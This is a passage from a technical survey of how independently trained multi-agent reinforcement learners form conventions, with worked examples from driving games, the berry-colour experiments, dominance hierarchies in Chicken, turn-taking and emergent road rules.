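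The form of exploration matters as well as the amount. Many Q-learners choose at random in a fixed fraction of cases and otherwise choose the action with the highest estimate, however small its advantage. With 10% random choices, 5% of drivers choose the wrong side, but the convention still forms. In a large group with accurate estimates, it would form at any exploration rate below 100%. Real estimates are noisy, so heavy exploration can still hide a small advantage.

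### How chance picks the side

A group that starts at exactly 50% stays there in this model, but a real group is unlikely to stay exactly balanced. If 100 drivers each toss a coin to choose a side, the share that keeps left has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the split is at least 55 to 45 more than a third of the time. With 10,000 drivers, the standard deviation is half a point, so at $b=4$ the feedback takes three or four more rounds to produce the same imbalance.

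Physicists call this symmetry breaking. The rules favour neither left nor right, but chance creates a difference and feedback amplifies it until one side becomes the convention. This explains how agents with the same algorithm, rewards and environment can settle on opposite conventions in different training runs. Young makes the same point about human communities, which can follow different norms even if they are alike in every measurable respect.

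### Conventions from purely local updates

The formula assumes that drivers respond to the share in the whole group. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, asked whether agents could settle on a convention using only their own experience. Their example was a factory whose robots have to join parts using one of two kinds of widget. Either works, but two robots that use different kinds face an expensive conversion. The widgets came on the market after the robots were programmed, so the designer couldn't have specified one in the code.

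In each iteration of the model, two randomly chosen agents out of $n$ play a game, such as one where both get 1 if their actions match and −1 otherwise. Each agent follows a rule called highest cumulative reward: it adds up the rewards it got from each action over the last $m$ iterations, and switches if the other action has the higher total. Agents can't use the names of the actions or the identities of their partners.

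In the two-way matching game, this amounts to doing what most of the partners an agent remembers did. When an agent meets someone keeping right, its total for left falls by 1 if it kept left, and its total for right rises by 1 if it kept right. Either way, the meeting pushes it equally far towards the right.

A small sample of partners is enough to produce the feedback. If 55% of the group keeps left, most of the five random partners an agent remembers will be left-keepers 59% of the time. This is nearly the same shift as in the formula with $b=4$, even though the agent doesn't know what share of the group keeps left.

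Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that, given enough time, the group reaches a convention with a probability as close to 1 as desired, and never leaves it once it has reached one. The convention is permanent only because the agents don't explore. Once everyone keeps left, every meeting adds to the total for left, and no agent tries the right.

Their theorem also covers the prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The rule eventually leads everyone to cooperate, because two defectors both lose and eventually stop defecting. Shoham and Tennenholtz call this a convention because they use the word for any restriction of the whole group to one action. But it isn't an equilibrium, because an agent that tried defecting would gain, so the result wouldn't survive ordinary exploration. In simulations,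 cooperation also took so long to emerge that they judged the rule useless for most practical purposes in this game.

### How much an agent should remember

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that, under any local rule, the number of meetings needed for $n$ agents to settle on a convention grows at least in proportion to $n\log n$. This is because an agent that starts with a different convention from the one the group settles on can't switch until it meets another agent. With 100 agents, it takes about 260 random meetings on average before everyone has had at least one.

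A simulation of the matching game used 100 agents and ran 4,000 trials per setting. After 800 meetings, or about 16 per agent, more than 85% of the agents agreed in 3,010 trials when agents remembered everything, and in 3,298 trials when each agent erased its memory whenever it changed its choice.

Forgetting helped because old meetings reflect how partners behaved before they switched conventions. But an agent with too short a memory has too small a sample. A longer memory amplifies an imbalance more, as long as the information is current. If 55% of the group keeps left, a majority of 21 random partners keeps left about 68% of the time, compared with 59% for five partners. The best window covered the last $2n$ to $3n$ meetings in the whole group, or only four to six of an agent's own. With the longer window, all the agents agreed within $3n\log n$ meetings, close to the theoretical limit.

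Independent Q-learners have the same difficulty with old experience in a replay buffer. Agents took longer to agree when they waited for more evidence before each update, although Shoham and Tennenholtz had thought a moderate delay might prevent hasty switching.

Adding more possible conventions slowed agreement surprisingly little. When agents copied the action they had seen most often in others, the number of successful trials halved only after the number of possible conventions had more than quadrupled.

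### Reinforcement learners that meet at random

Sen and Airiau replaced this special-purpose rule with standard learning algorithms in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*. Their agents learn from repeated encounters with different members of a population, a process Sen and Airiau call social learning. It is harder in one respect than learning with a fixed partner, because an agent has to find a policy that works with everyone and can't adapt to one individual.

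Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008), in *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, ran such a population of 225 agents on the driving game, with a reward of 4 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. Each agent learned from its own meetings, without knowing whom it had met. The Q-learners made 10% of their choices at random, so even complete agreement would earn them only about 3.53 on average. The researchers therefore set a strict test by counting a norm as established at an average reward of 3.5.

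Every type of learner tested settled on a side, left or right, but at very different speeds. Q-learners needed about 100 iterations. Learners using WoLF-PHC, an algorithm that makes larger changes when it is losing, needed about 1,000. Fictitious play, in which an agent counts its partners' past actions and chooses the best response to them, needed about 50,000. Left and right each became the convention in roughly half of the runs, as symmetry breaking would predict.

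The population has to mix for separate learners to settle on a single convention. In an earlier paper, *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, the same researchers report that agents reached a common norm when any agent could meet any other, but that two groups which rarely met could form different ones.

Other learning rules give similar results. Zschache (2017) found that simulated actors could also establish a convention through melioration learning, a form of reinforcement learning supported by behavioural experiments. Using joint information doesn't necessarily make learning faster. In a simple matching game, Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners were barely faster than independent learners, since both learn from the same feedback.

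The feedback reverses when agents have to do different things. In the corridor robots' standoff, one robot has to stay and the other has to change lanes. If most robots in a large population stay, changing lanes earns a higher reward, so the share that stays falls back towards half. Anonymous robots with a single policy can't form a convention this way.

Separate learners can settle on a convention if each one's position gives it a role. Mukherjee and colleagues let every agent learn a separate policy for each of the two roles in a game. At a crossroads, for example, a driver's role could depend on whether the other car is on the left or the right. If more drivers start to wait for a car on their left, going first becomes safer for drivers who have a car on their right. This gives drivers with a car on their left more reason to wait, so the feedback is positive.

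### Which convention survives rare mistakes

Chance determines which of two equally good conventions a group settles on, but payoffs matter when one is better or safer. The economist Peyton Young analysed this in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993). His players choose the best reply to a limited sample of what others have done, and occasionally make mistakes. Sometimes enough mistakes coincide to move the group from one convention to another. If mistakes are very rare, then in the long run the group typically spends almost all of its time in the convention that takes the most mistakes to leave.

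Suppose ten hunters play the stag hunt with each other, and a hare is now worth 1.2. A hunter earns 2 from a stag if the other hunter also goes for it, so stag is the better choice only if more than 60% of the others hunt it. If everyone hunts stag, four simultaneous mistakes are enough to make hare the better choice for the rest, but it takes six to make stag the better choice if everyone hunts hare.

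If each hunter makes a mistake 1% of the time, the group switches from stag to hare about once in 500,000 rounds and from hare to stag about once in five billion. In the long run, it therefore hunts hare roughly 99.99% of the time, although everyone would earn more from stag. Economists call hunting hare the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning the one an agent should choose if it thinks its partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare.

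In other games, the better convention wins. If both-left earned each driver 0.6, both-right earned 1 and a mismatch earned nothing, more than 37.5% of drivers would have to make mistakes to dislodge the left-hand convention, but more than 62.5% to dislodge the right-hand one. Young (1996) proved something similar in *Social Coordination and Social Change* for larger games in which the parties get nothing unless they all agree on an option. The conventions that last are efficient, meaning that no alternative is better for everyone, and they tend not to leave any group very dissatisfied.

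His example is ownership of property in marriage. Sole ownership by the man is worth 5 to men and 1 to women, sole ownership by the woman is worth 1 to men and 5 to women, and joint ownership is worth 3 to each. If the custom is that men own everything, a woman does better to propose joint ownership once more than a quarter of men would accept it, because at a quarter her expected payoffs from the two proposals are equal (3 × 1/4 = 1 × 3/4). Joint ownership is more stable, since 3/8 of one sex would have to start proposing an arrangement that favours the other before the custom changed. The same reasoning suggests that a rule which always makes one firm's robots give way is less stable than one that shares the delays.

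These results describe the very long run, and training may end well before then. Ten hunters who happen to start with stag would probably keep hunting it for hundreds of thousands of rounds. Engineers also usually reduce exploration as training goes on, which makes the agents even less likely to leave their first convention. For a single run, the starting point and early chance events probably predict the convention better than risk dominance does.

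### Guarantees for policy gradient learners

The strongest guarantees for independent policy gradient learners apply to potential games. In these games, whenever one agent alone changes its action, its payoff changes by exactly as much as a single function $\Phi$, the potential, which is the same for all agents. Every task with a shared reward is a potential game, because the reward can serve as the potential.

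In the driving game, suppose one driver keeps left with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$. Both earn

$$J=pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

on average. The first driver can raise this by moving $p$ in the direction of $\partial J/\partial p=2q-1$, and the second by moving $q$ in the direction of $2p-1$. Say $p=0.55$ and $q=0.52$, and each driver moves by 0.1 times its own slope. Then $p$ rises to 0.554 and $q$ to 0.530. Both slopes are now steeper, and the drivers continue until both always keep left. More generally, they end up on the left if $p+q$ starts above 1 and on the right if it starts below.

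This works because each driver's slope is one component of the gradient of $J$. When both take small steps along their own slopes, they increase $J$ just as a single optimiser would, even though neither has access to the other's policy. The same argument applies to any potential game with one state.

Theorists have extended the result to Markov potential games, which have many states. Independent policy gradient learners converge to a Nash equilibrium in these games if every agent observes the full state, stores its action probabilities in a table, explores every state sufficiently and updates its policy in small enough steps.

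The theorem doesn't guarantee that the learners will settle on the best convention. If both-left earns only 0.6, the first driver's slope becomes $1.6q-1$. Two drivers who start by keeping left 70% of the time each have a slope of 0.12, so they keep left more and more often and eventually earn 0.6 instead of the 1 they would earn by both keeping right. In the climbing game, too, learners that start at random drift towards a safe pair of actions whose reward is less than half the maximum.

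Increasing the potential doesn't guarantee a high reward. In the stag hunt with a hare worth 1.2, a hunter whose partner hunts stag gains 0.8 by also hunting stag, and a hunter whose partner hunts hare gains 1.2 by also hunting hare. If the potential is set to 0 when the hunters choose differently, it is 0.8 when both hunt stag and 1.2 when both hunt hare. Young shows that the logit rule favours the state with the highest potential in the long run. Here, that state is both hunting hare, which has a lower payoff than both hunting stag.

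### Where the guarantees fail

Large steps can prevent convergence even in the driving game. Suppose one driver keeps left 90% of the time and the other 10%, and both respond to each other simultaneously by the logit rule with $b=4$. The first driver drops to 4% and the second jumps to 96%. They have swapped sides but still don't match, and they will keep swapping.

People do the same when they meet in a doorway and both step to the same side. A little inertia solves the problem. In Young's 1996 model, each person repeats their previous choice with some probability, so eventually one switches while the other stays. Small gradient steps have a similar effect, because neither driver changes much before the other's behaviour has changed too.

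Partial observations are a more serious limitation for robots with short-range sensors. Gradient ascent can then stop at a pair of policies that no small change to either one improves, although one agent could gain by switching to a very different policy. Such a pair isn't an equilibrium. Neural networks can cause the same problem even if the agents observe everything.

Conflicting interests can remove the potential. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. Geng and colleagues studied a version with two states and found that, without exploration, the learners never settled. Their policies cycled when they gave little weight to future rewards and became chaotic when they gave more.

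Geng and colleagues also proved a more general result about independent actor-critic learning without exploration. As learning changes the policies in a starting region, a suitably weighted volume of that region stays constant. The region can stretch in one direction while it shrinks in another, but it can't contract to a point, so an equilibrium in which the agents randomise can't attract all the policies around it. Two drivers can still learn to keep left, because the policy they approach doesn't randomise.

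With enough exploration, the players in matching pennies converged on randomising. In a prisoner's dilemma where defection damages the environment, an intermediate amount of exploration removed mutual defection as a lasting outcome, and the agents learned to cooperate if they gave enough weight to future rewards. Exploration can destroy a useful convention, as in the driving game, or help agents escape a bad outcome, so the right level depends on the task.

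### Learners that organise their own supervisors

Zhang, Lesser and Abdallah proposed a partly centralised approach in 2010, which engineers can use if they doubt that separate learners will agree. The agents keep their own policies and learn from their own rewards, but they negotiate to form groups of agents whose actions strongly affect each other. Each group has a supervisor that coordinates how its members explore. In an office building, robots that use the same corridor might share a supervisor, while robots on different floors would not need to.

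In *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence*, Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018) report that a supervisory hierarchy had already made simulated package routing much more efficient, and they apply the idea to conventions. After each round, agents report their actions and rewards to a supervisor, which is itself one of the learners. Neighbouring supervisors can also exchange information. Each supervisor then issues rules and suggestions, which its subordinates combine with what they have learned themselves.

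Pooling reports is most useful when rewards are noisy and mistakes are heavily penalised. In one of the test games, two good joint actions give a reward of 8 or 12 at random, and a safer one gives 0 or 14. If the agents choose actions from different good pairs, they lose 20 or 40. A supervisor can tell bad luck from a partner's exploration more easily than a lone learner can, because it averages over many pairs. Yang and colleagues found that norms emerged faster with supervisors than with earlier methods, and in a wider range of games.

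Their supervisors are not fully self-organised, because the designer chooses how to divide the agents into groups, for instance at random. Zhang, Lesser and Abdallah leave that choice to the agents, although a designer still has to write the negotiation procedure. In both systems the supervisors collect information that separate learners lack, so a convention that forms under them is weaker evidence of what agents can achieve alone. Unlike a central critic, this approach requires robots to communicate while they learn, but no single machine needs every robot's observations, and the system can keep adapting after the engineer has left.

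## Experiments in which separately trained agents formed conventions

In the driving game, an agent picks left or right and is rewarded immediately. In larger tasks, following a convention can take hundreds of steps, and the agents first have to discover that they can follow one. Researchers have observed agents settling on a common crop, a pecking order, a way of taking turns and a set of traffic rules. These results are evidence of self-organisation only if the agents learned separately, which rules out the traffic result because those cars did not.

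### A field with five colours of berry

Köster and colleagues put 24 agents in a grid world with 685 berry plants, 137 in each of five colours. An agent earns a reward of 2 for eating a ripe berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. It can also change an unripe plant to any colour, or zap another agent, which removes that agent for 200 of the episode's 8,000 steps. Each agent sees only an 11 × 11 window of the field.

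A plant ripens faster when more plants in the field have its colour, and the effect grows steeply. The published formula has a linear and a cubic term. If the cubic term dominates, a plant in a field of one colour ripens 125 times as fast as a plant in an even mix of five colours. All the agents can therefore eat far more if the whole field is one colour, but they prefer different colours.

Training was fairly strictly decentralised. Each agent had its own neural network, which learned only from that agent's observations and rewards, and there was no central critic. However, the agents learned in the same run, with the same algorithm and network design. They also had a useful signal from the environment, because each agent's body took on the colour it had last planted.

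Once the field has a single colour, agents have little reason to change it. Suppose an agent could convert a share $\delta$ of the plants to its favourite colour, and that it values those berries $t$ times as much as the others. If $F(x)$ is the ripening rate of a colour with share $x$, Köster and colleagues show that the agent loses by converting them whenever

$$t<\frac{F(1)-F(1-\delta)}{F(\delta)}$$

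With a purely cubic $F$ and $\delta=0.1$, the right-hand side is (1 − 0.729)/0.001 = 271. In most of the experiments $t$ was 2, so each of the five single-colour fields is an equilibrium.

### A measure of conventionality

Köster and colleagues treat convention as a matter of degree. They compare the actual mix of colours, $\Sigma$, with the mix that would result if every agent single-mindedly planted its own favourite. If $N_k$ of the $N$ agents prefer colour $k$ and all are equally good at planting, this "taste-seeking" mix is

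$$\Sigma_{TS}=\Big(\frac{N_1}{N},\dots,\frac{N_K}{N}\Big)$$

The degree of conventionality is the distance between the two mixes:

$$C=\mathcal{M}(\Sigma_{TS},\Sigma)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ can be any measure of distance between distributions. One option is half the sum of the absolute differences. With four groups of six agents, the taste-seeking mix is 25% of each favourite colour and none of the fifth. An entirely red field then has $C=0.75$. A field that is 58% red, with the rest split evenly, has $C\approx0.44$.

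The measure reflects how far agents have departed from their own tastes, which a convention requires when tastes conflict, but it doesn't show that they did so because of one another. An untouched field with 20% of each colour already has $C=0.2$. Runs in which the field started entirely yellow give better evidence of a convention, because the agents left it yellow even when all 24 preferred red.

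When agents have no prior preferences, researchers can measure agreement directly. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) studied populations of agents that develop a vocabulary. A speaker picks a symbol for one object in a scene, and a listener has to work out which object it means. Conventionality is the probability that two agents use the same symbol for the same scene. If 90% of agents used one symbol and 10% used another, conventionality would be 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%.

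Toquebiau and colleagues found that populations of agents that shared no parameters or gradients converged on common symbols, and that more conventional languages were easier to learn. However, listeners learned from more than their own rewards, because they found out the right answer after choosing wrongly and were also trained to imitate speakers.

### Free-riding and the start-up problem

Köster and colleagues varied the starting field and the agents' tastes to separate two obstacles:

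| Field at the start | Favourite colours | Obstacle | Berries eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour | Same for all | None | Most |
| One colour | Four equal groups | None, but rewards are unequal | Most |
| Five colours | Same for all | Free-riding | Fewer |
| Five colours | Four equal groups | Free-riding and start-up | Fewest |

Free-riding occurs even when all the agents want the same colour. An agent that plants gives up time it could spend eating, while all 24 agents can eat the extra berries. Suppose that an agent could eat one berry in the time it takes to convert one plant, and that the conversion produces ten more berries over the episode. If the agents share these equally, the planter gets back only about 0.4 of a berry. It eats more by leaving the planting to others, even though each conversion would give the group a net gain of nine berries.

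In the experiment, agents agreed on a colour but stopped adding to it once it covered about 58% of the field. If ripening follows the cubic term, plants of that colour ripen only about a fifth as fast as they would in a field of one colour.

The start-up problem arises earlier, when no colour has a clear lead. An agent that plants green may undo the work of one that plants red, so neither has much reason to plant. With four equal groups, the agents zapped each other more and no colour became dominant. When Köster and colleagues gave the agents no favourite colour, the field became much less mixed, which supports the view that conflicting tastes were the main obstacle.

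Making one group larger helped, because its members' work was less likely to be wasted. Agents planted very little when the largest group was below a certain size. Above that size, planting could rise quickly until free-riding set in. All seven runs that reached a high harvest had a large yellow group and plenty of yellow berries. But other runs with a large group failed, so a large group seems necessary but not sufficient.

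### Minorities that plant the majority's colour

In longer runs, Köster and colleagues used groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents. The largest group preferred red but made up less than half the population. Each group first learned to plant its own colour, and green and yellow survived for a while alongside red. The blue group then started to plant red, and the yellow group later did too. As red spread, total planting fell, probably because agents were no longer undoing each other's work.

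The blue and yellow groups supported red because each agent was learning from its own rewards, and common red berries worth 1 each can yield more reward overall than rare blue ones worth 2. Their support made red ripen even faster, which gave the remaining agents more reason to switch. This is the same feedback as in the driving game, except that some agents have to overcome a preference for another colour.

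Red was also the best colour for the group as a whole. In an all-red field, the average berry is worth (11 × 2 + 13 × 1)/24 = 1.46, compared with 1.17 if every berry were a colour that only four agents prefer. The agents that prefer red still earn twice as much per berry as the others.

Köster and colleagues count at least eleven stable states: five fields of a single colour, five partial ones at about 58%, and one in which no colour leads. They call all eleven conventions. The single-colour fields clearly qualify, and the partial ones probably do too, although the proof that single-colour fields are equilibria doesn't cover them. The state with no leading colour is better described as a failure to form a convention, because its agents mostly work against each other.

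The agents' learning was habitual and slow. In one variant, 12 networks controlled the 24 players, with a new random draw in each episode, so sometimes many more players than usual preferred red. The agents did not learn to detect which colour had the most support and plant that one, though they could have. Their behaviour changed only gradually over many episodes.

### Strong tastes, bright colours and punishment

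Köster and colleagues found that a minority could shift the field towards its preferred colour when its reward for that colour was very high. In their experiment, 16 agents preferred one colour and earned the usual reward of 2 for it, while the researchers varied how much the other eight earned from their own favourite. The shift can be efficient, because total reward per berry is higher in the minority's colour if the minority earns more than 3 for it.

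The researchers also expected a few enthusiasts to help a group by planting first. They compared two groups whose members all earned 3 for their favourite with a third whose members earned between 2 and 5, also averaging 3. The uniform groups usually did better. The comparison used only six runs, but it suggests that a group needs most of its members to act alike, and that a few enthusiasts can't easily make up for the rest.

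In an experiment with four equal groups, Köster and colleagues made one colour much brighter than the others, and that colour spread. Image-processing networks add up pixel values, so a bright plant produces a stronger signal. The agents' networks were separate but had the same design, and therefore the same bias. An engineer could use such a bias to steer a group towards a chosen convention. Agreement among separate learners can therefore partly reflect a common design, as with the tie-breaking rule that made predators move right together.

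Punishment by zapping had mixed effects. In this game, groups formed a more thorough convention when Köster and colleagues disabled zapping. Agents zapped more when added walls made it harder to escape. An agent can zap a rival just to get its berries, so zapping doesn't necessarily discourage planting the wrong colour.

Vinitsky and colleagues found that punishment can help if agents coordinate it. They used a version with three colours, where half the agents preferred red, half preferred green and none preferred blue. Each agent had a private network but could see a public record of who had zapped whom and in what situation. From this record it learned to predict what the group would punish. It earned a small bonus for zapping in those situations and a penalty for zapping in others.

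Over 20 runs, this raised the average share of the leading colour above 50% and increased rewards. The number of zaps hardly changed, so the improvement seems to come from better-aimed punishment. The method is less decentralised than that of Köster and colleagues, because all agents learn from the same public record. In a related game about cleaning up pollution, agents that learned only from the zaps they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the public record.

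Some groups settled on blue, so every agent earned 1 per berry. In a red field, half the agents would have earned 2 and the rest still 1. This is a counterexample to Köster and colleagues' theorem that every single-colour field is Pareto optimal, meaning no change could help one agent without harming another. The theorem holds only for colours that some agents prefer.

The berry game has since become a standard test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of multi-agent environments, includes a version with 16 players, 348 plants and three colours.

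### Pecking orders in the game of Chicken

Agents in the berry field can all do the same thing. In other tasks, the agents have to do different things, like the two robots that meet in one lane. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied this problem with Chicken, a game in which two agents contest something and each either fights (hawk) or yields (dove):

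| | Other agent: dove | Other agent: hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| Hawk | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

In each of the two pure equilibria, one agent plays hawk and the other plays dove. The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent plays hawk with probability 5/13, or about 38%, and earns −0.77 on average.

Each population had six agents, which the environment paired at random in every episode for a single round. Populations never mixed. Each agent observed only a number identifying its opponent. Each learned with PPO, using its own network and rewards, and updated its policy after every 512 episodes. This counts as decentralised training, although the agents again used the same algorithm and learned at the same time. The designer also supplied the fixed identifiers.

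Rachum and colleagues define an agent's aggressiveness towards an opponent as the share of their meetings in which it plays hawk. They say that agent A dominates agent B if A's aggressiveness towards B exceeds B's towards A by more than 0.55. Across 300 populations, the agents developed stable patterns of dominance, and most of these were linear: one agent dominated all the others, a second dominated all but the first, and so on down to an agent that yielded to everyone.

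The result is a convention under the equilibrium definition. If B always plays hawk against A, then A earns −2 by yielding and −10 by fighting, and B would likewise yield if A always played hawk. But the agent that yields is worse off than it would be with no convention, when it would earn −0.77 in the mixed equilibrium. In the standoff between robots with different owners, by contrast, even the disadvantaged robot gained from having a rule.

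In a perfectly linear hierarchy, the six agents would earn these rewards per round on average:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 5.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −2.0 |

The bottom agent would be better off in the mixed equilibrium, and the bottom two would be better off if everyone always yielded. The total is still as high as possible, because a hawk and a dove earn 3 together and no other pair of actions earns more than 0.

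### Why the hierarchies were not random

The 300 populations produced 248 distinct hierarchies. Only 17 of these contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A.

Of the 248 distinct hierarchies, 231 were linear, far more than chance would produce. Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns of dominance, of which only 6! = 720 (2.2%) are linear. If a coin toss had decided which agent dominated in each pair, about seven of the 300 populations would have had a linear hierarchy.

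However, which agent reached the top does look random. Most hierarchies appeared in only one population, and the most common appeared in three. If each cyclic hierarchy appeared once, then 283 populations had linear hierarchies. Drawing 283 times at random from the 720 possible linear rankings would produce about 234 different ones on average, very close to the 231 in the experiment. An engineer could predict that such a group will form a ranking, but not where any particular agent would rank.

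Linear hierarchies would not be so common if each pair's outcome were independent of the others. An animal that loses one fight is more likely to lose the next, even against a different opponent. A similar effect is plausible here because each agent uses the same network against all five opponents, so learning to yield to one may make it more likely to yield to the others. The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

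Rachum and colleagues also compared their agents with animals. Hens in 14 groups of four tended to keep their positions, as the agents did. In both 20 groups of 12 mice and simulated groups of 12, the top- and bottom-ranked individuals were the least likely to be part of a cycle. However, the researchers chose the agents' learning rate to make the simulations match the mice as closely as possible, which weakens this comparison as evidence.

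### Recognising opponents and teaching newcomers

To test whether agents need to recognise their opponents, Rachum and colleagues sometimes replaced the identifier with a random number. They varied the replacement rate from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and trained ten populations at each rate. The more accurately agents could identify their opponents, the more strongly they formed dominance relationships. Because the researchers changed nothing else, the result is good evidence that recognition causes the hierarchies.

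Agents that can't recognise one another can still divide into fixed roles, but they can't form a full ranking. In one equilibrium, two of the six agents always play hawk and the other four always play dove. A hawk meets the other hawk one time in five and earns 2 on average, compared with −0.4 if it switched to dove. A dove earns −0.8, compared with −1 if it switched to hawk. These roles rank the eight hawk-dove pairs but leave the other seven pairs unranked.

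The hierarchy can also pass to new agents. Rachum and colleagues put some agents from an experienced population in a new group, filled the remaining places with untrained agents, and let the newcomers learn. They then measured the percentage of newcomer pairs that had the same dominance relationship as the agents they had replaced. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median was 80%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

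The experienced agents take no part in the rounds between newcomers, but a newcomer can infer something about its rank from how they treat it. If an experienced agent yields to one newcomer and fights another, the first newcomer should rank above the second in a linear hierarchy. On average, two experienced agents would settle the order of half the newcomers' pairs in this way. If the other half came out at random, the expected match would be 75%, close to the experimental result. Newcomers could reach this result without reasoning about rank, by becoming generally more or less aggressive depending on how the experienced agents treat them.

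The experienced agents also enforce the existing order without being rewarded for it. An agent that has learned to play hawk against a certain opponent keeps doing so, so a newcomer that responds with hawk gets −10.

### Taking turns

Two agents that compete for the same prize can share it equally by taking turns. The agents in the Chicken experiments couldn't do this because they couldn't observe what had happened in earlier rounds.

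In *Modeling the Formation of Social Conventions from Embodied Real-Time Interactions* (Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues, 2020), two simulated robots drive towards two reward spots, one worth 1 and the other worth 2 or 4. If both reach the same spot, neither gets anything. Before each round, each robot chooses to head for the high reward, head for the low one or make no commitment. It bases this choice only on whether it got the high reward, got the low reward or tied in the last round. To take turns, the robots only need to go for the low reward after getting the high one, and the high reward after getting the low one. After a tie, both robots are in the same situation, so they must rely on chance to choose different spots.

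The robots learned separately with an actor-critic method and shared no values or policies. However, the designers also built in two reflexes, which steered the robots towards rewards and away from each other. The table compares their results with those of people who played the same game. Each range covers the two sizes of high reward, and lower surprise means that the outcomes were more predictable:

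| | Efficiency | Fairness | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, learning only, no change of course | 0.45–0.46 | 0.50–0.61 | 1.16–1.18 |
| People, no change of course | 0.69–0.70 | 0.50–0.61 | 0.61 |
| Robots, learning and reflexes | 0.86–0.88 | 0.68–0.69 | 1.09–1.17 |
| People, free to change course | 0.84–0.85 | 0.69 | 0.56–0.61 |

Efficiency is the share of the available reward that the pair collected. Robots that chose a spot at random would tie half the time and score 0.5, so learning alone did slightly worse than chance over the 50 or 60 rounds. The reflexes account for most of the improvement because they let a robot swerve away at the last moment, which helps the pair coordinate but doesn't require a convention.

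Some pairs formed conventions. Freire and colleagues show one pair that took turns and another in which the same robot kept getting the high reward. Stable patterns like these were more common when the high reward was worth 4. On average, though, the robots' behaviour was much less predictable than people's, and pairs did not reliably take turns.

Larger groups are even less likely to take turns on their own. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of two to ten Q-learners that compete for one prize. An agent that claims the prize alone gets the full reward. If several but not all agents claim it, each claimant gets a small share, and if all do, nobody gets anything. The Q-learners scored worse than randomly moving agents on all six of the study's measures of turn-taking.

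Standard measures hid this failure, since reward fairness often exceeded 0.9. If agent A wins the first 50 rounds and B the next 50, each earns as much as if they had alternated. Papadopoulos and colleagues also point out that earlier studies of the two-robot game, including that of Freire and colleagues, didn't consistently compare their results with random play.

### Road rules from one shared network

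The most familiar conventions in these experiments are also the weakest evidence of self-organisation. Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, trained simulated cars to reach their destinations quickly without crashing. The cars developed seven behaviours similar to human road rules:

| Behaviour | Main result |
|---|---|
| Obeying traffic lights | More common in denser traffic and with noisier sensors |
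| Keeping to lanes | Eight cars at a crossing used two lanes on the right |
| Right of way | The first car to arrive left first about 85% of the time |
| Signalling | A one-bit message carried more information about a car's heading when sensors were noisier |
| Fast lanes | Faster cars moved to the right |
| Safe following distance | Cars kept it 98.45% of the time, compared with 99.56% for human drivers |
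| Slowing for pedestrians | Most cars stayed more than six metres away |

All the cars used the same policy network. A centralised critic took in every car's observations, and training maximised the sum of their rewards. This is CTDE. Like corridor robots that share a network, the cars didn't have to agree on which side to use.

Some of the seven behaviours are not conventions either. A car should slow down for a pedestrian whatever other cars do, and the same is mostly true of keeping a safe distance. The cars' response to traffic lights is a better example of a convention. The cars received one of three numbers with no built-in meaning, and Pal and colleagues worked out afterwards which number the cars treated as red. If all the other cars swapped the numbers they treated as stop and go, the remaining car would do best to swap them too. Lanes and signals are conventions for the same reason.

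The experiments do show when such rules are useful. A single car ignored the lights because it had no other car to collide with. At low density, cars at a crossing moved as if around a roundabout, and at higher density they formed lanes. Noise made the cars rely more on lanes and lights because they could no longer detect each other well enough to improvise. However, they learned poorly when 75% of the sensor readings were missing. These findings about density and noise might well carry over to separate learners, but they don't show whether separate learners would agree on the same rules.

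### Who gains from each convention

The cases differ in what the agents shared and observed, and in who benefits:

| Convention | Shared in training, apart from the run and algorithm | What agents need to observe | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berry colour (Köster and colleagues) | Nothing | Colours of nearby plants | Everyone, but most of all the group whose favourite wins |
| Pecking order (Rachum and colleagues) | Nothing | Opponent's identity | Mainly the higher ranks; the lowest loses |
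| Turn-taking (Freire and colleagues) | Nothing, but both robots have the same built-in reflexes | Outcome of the last round | Both robots equally |
| Vocabulary (Toquebiau and colleagues) | Nothing, but listeners learn the right answer after a mistake | The scene and the speaker's symbol | Speaker and listener equally |
| Road rules (Pal and colleagues) | Policy network, critic and objective | Nearby objects and traffic lights | Road users in general |

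In these experiments, efficient conventions are not necessarily fair. The pecking order achieves the highest possible total reward but distributes it very unequally. The berry convention leaves much of the possible harvest unused, but even agents that dislike the winning colour can do better under it than in a mixed field. Perfect turn-taking would be both efficient and fair, but separate learners achieved it least reliably.

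What agents can observe limits which of these conventions they can form. Agents that recognise each other but remember nothing can rank themselves, and agents that remember the last round can take turns. If two firms' robots share a corridor and can identify each other's owner, they could learn the convention "firm A's robots go first" without anyone intending it. If they also had a record of who yielded last time, they could learn to take turns, which would be fairer, but the results of Freire and Papadopoulos suggest that they might not.

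## Whether a convention survives changes in the group or its surroundings

A group that has settled on a convention may later face conditions that were absent when the convention formed. For corridor robots that keep right, at least five things can change:

- Noise and failures: a sensor misses an obstacle, or a robot breaks down and blocks a lane.
- Growth and crowding: more robots have to use the same corridor.
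- Turnover: untrained robots gradually replace experienced ones.
- A determined minority: some robots keep left whatever the others do.
- New payoffs: a loading bay opens on the left, and keeping left becomes better for everyone.

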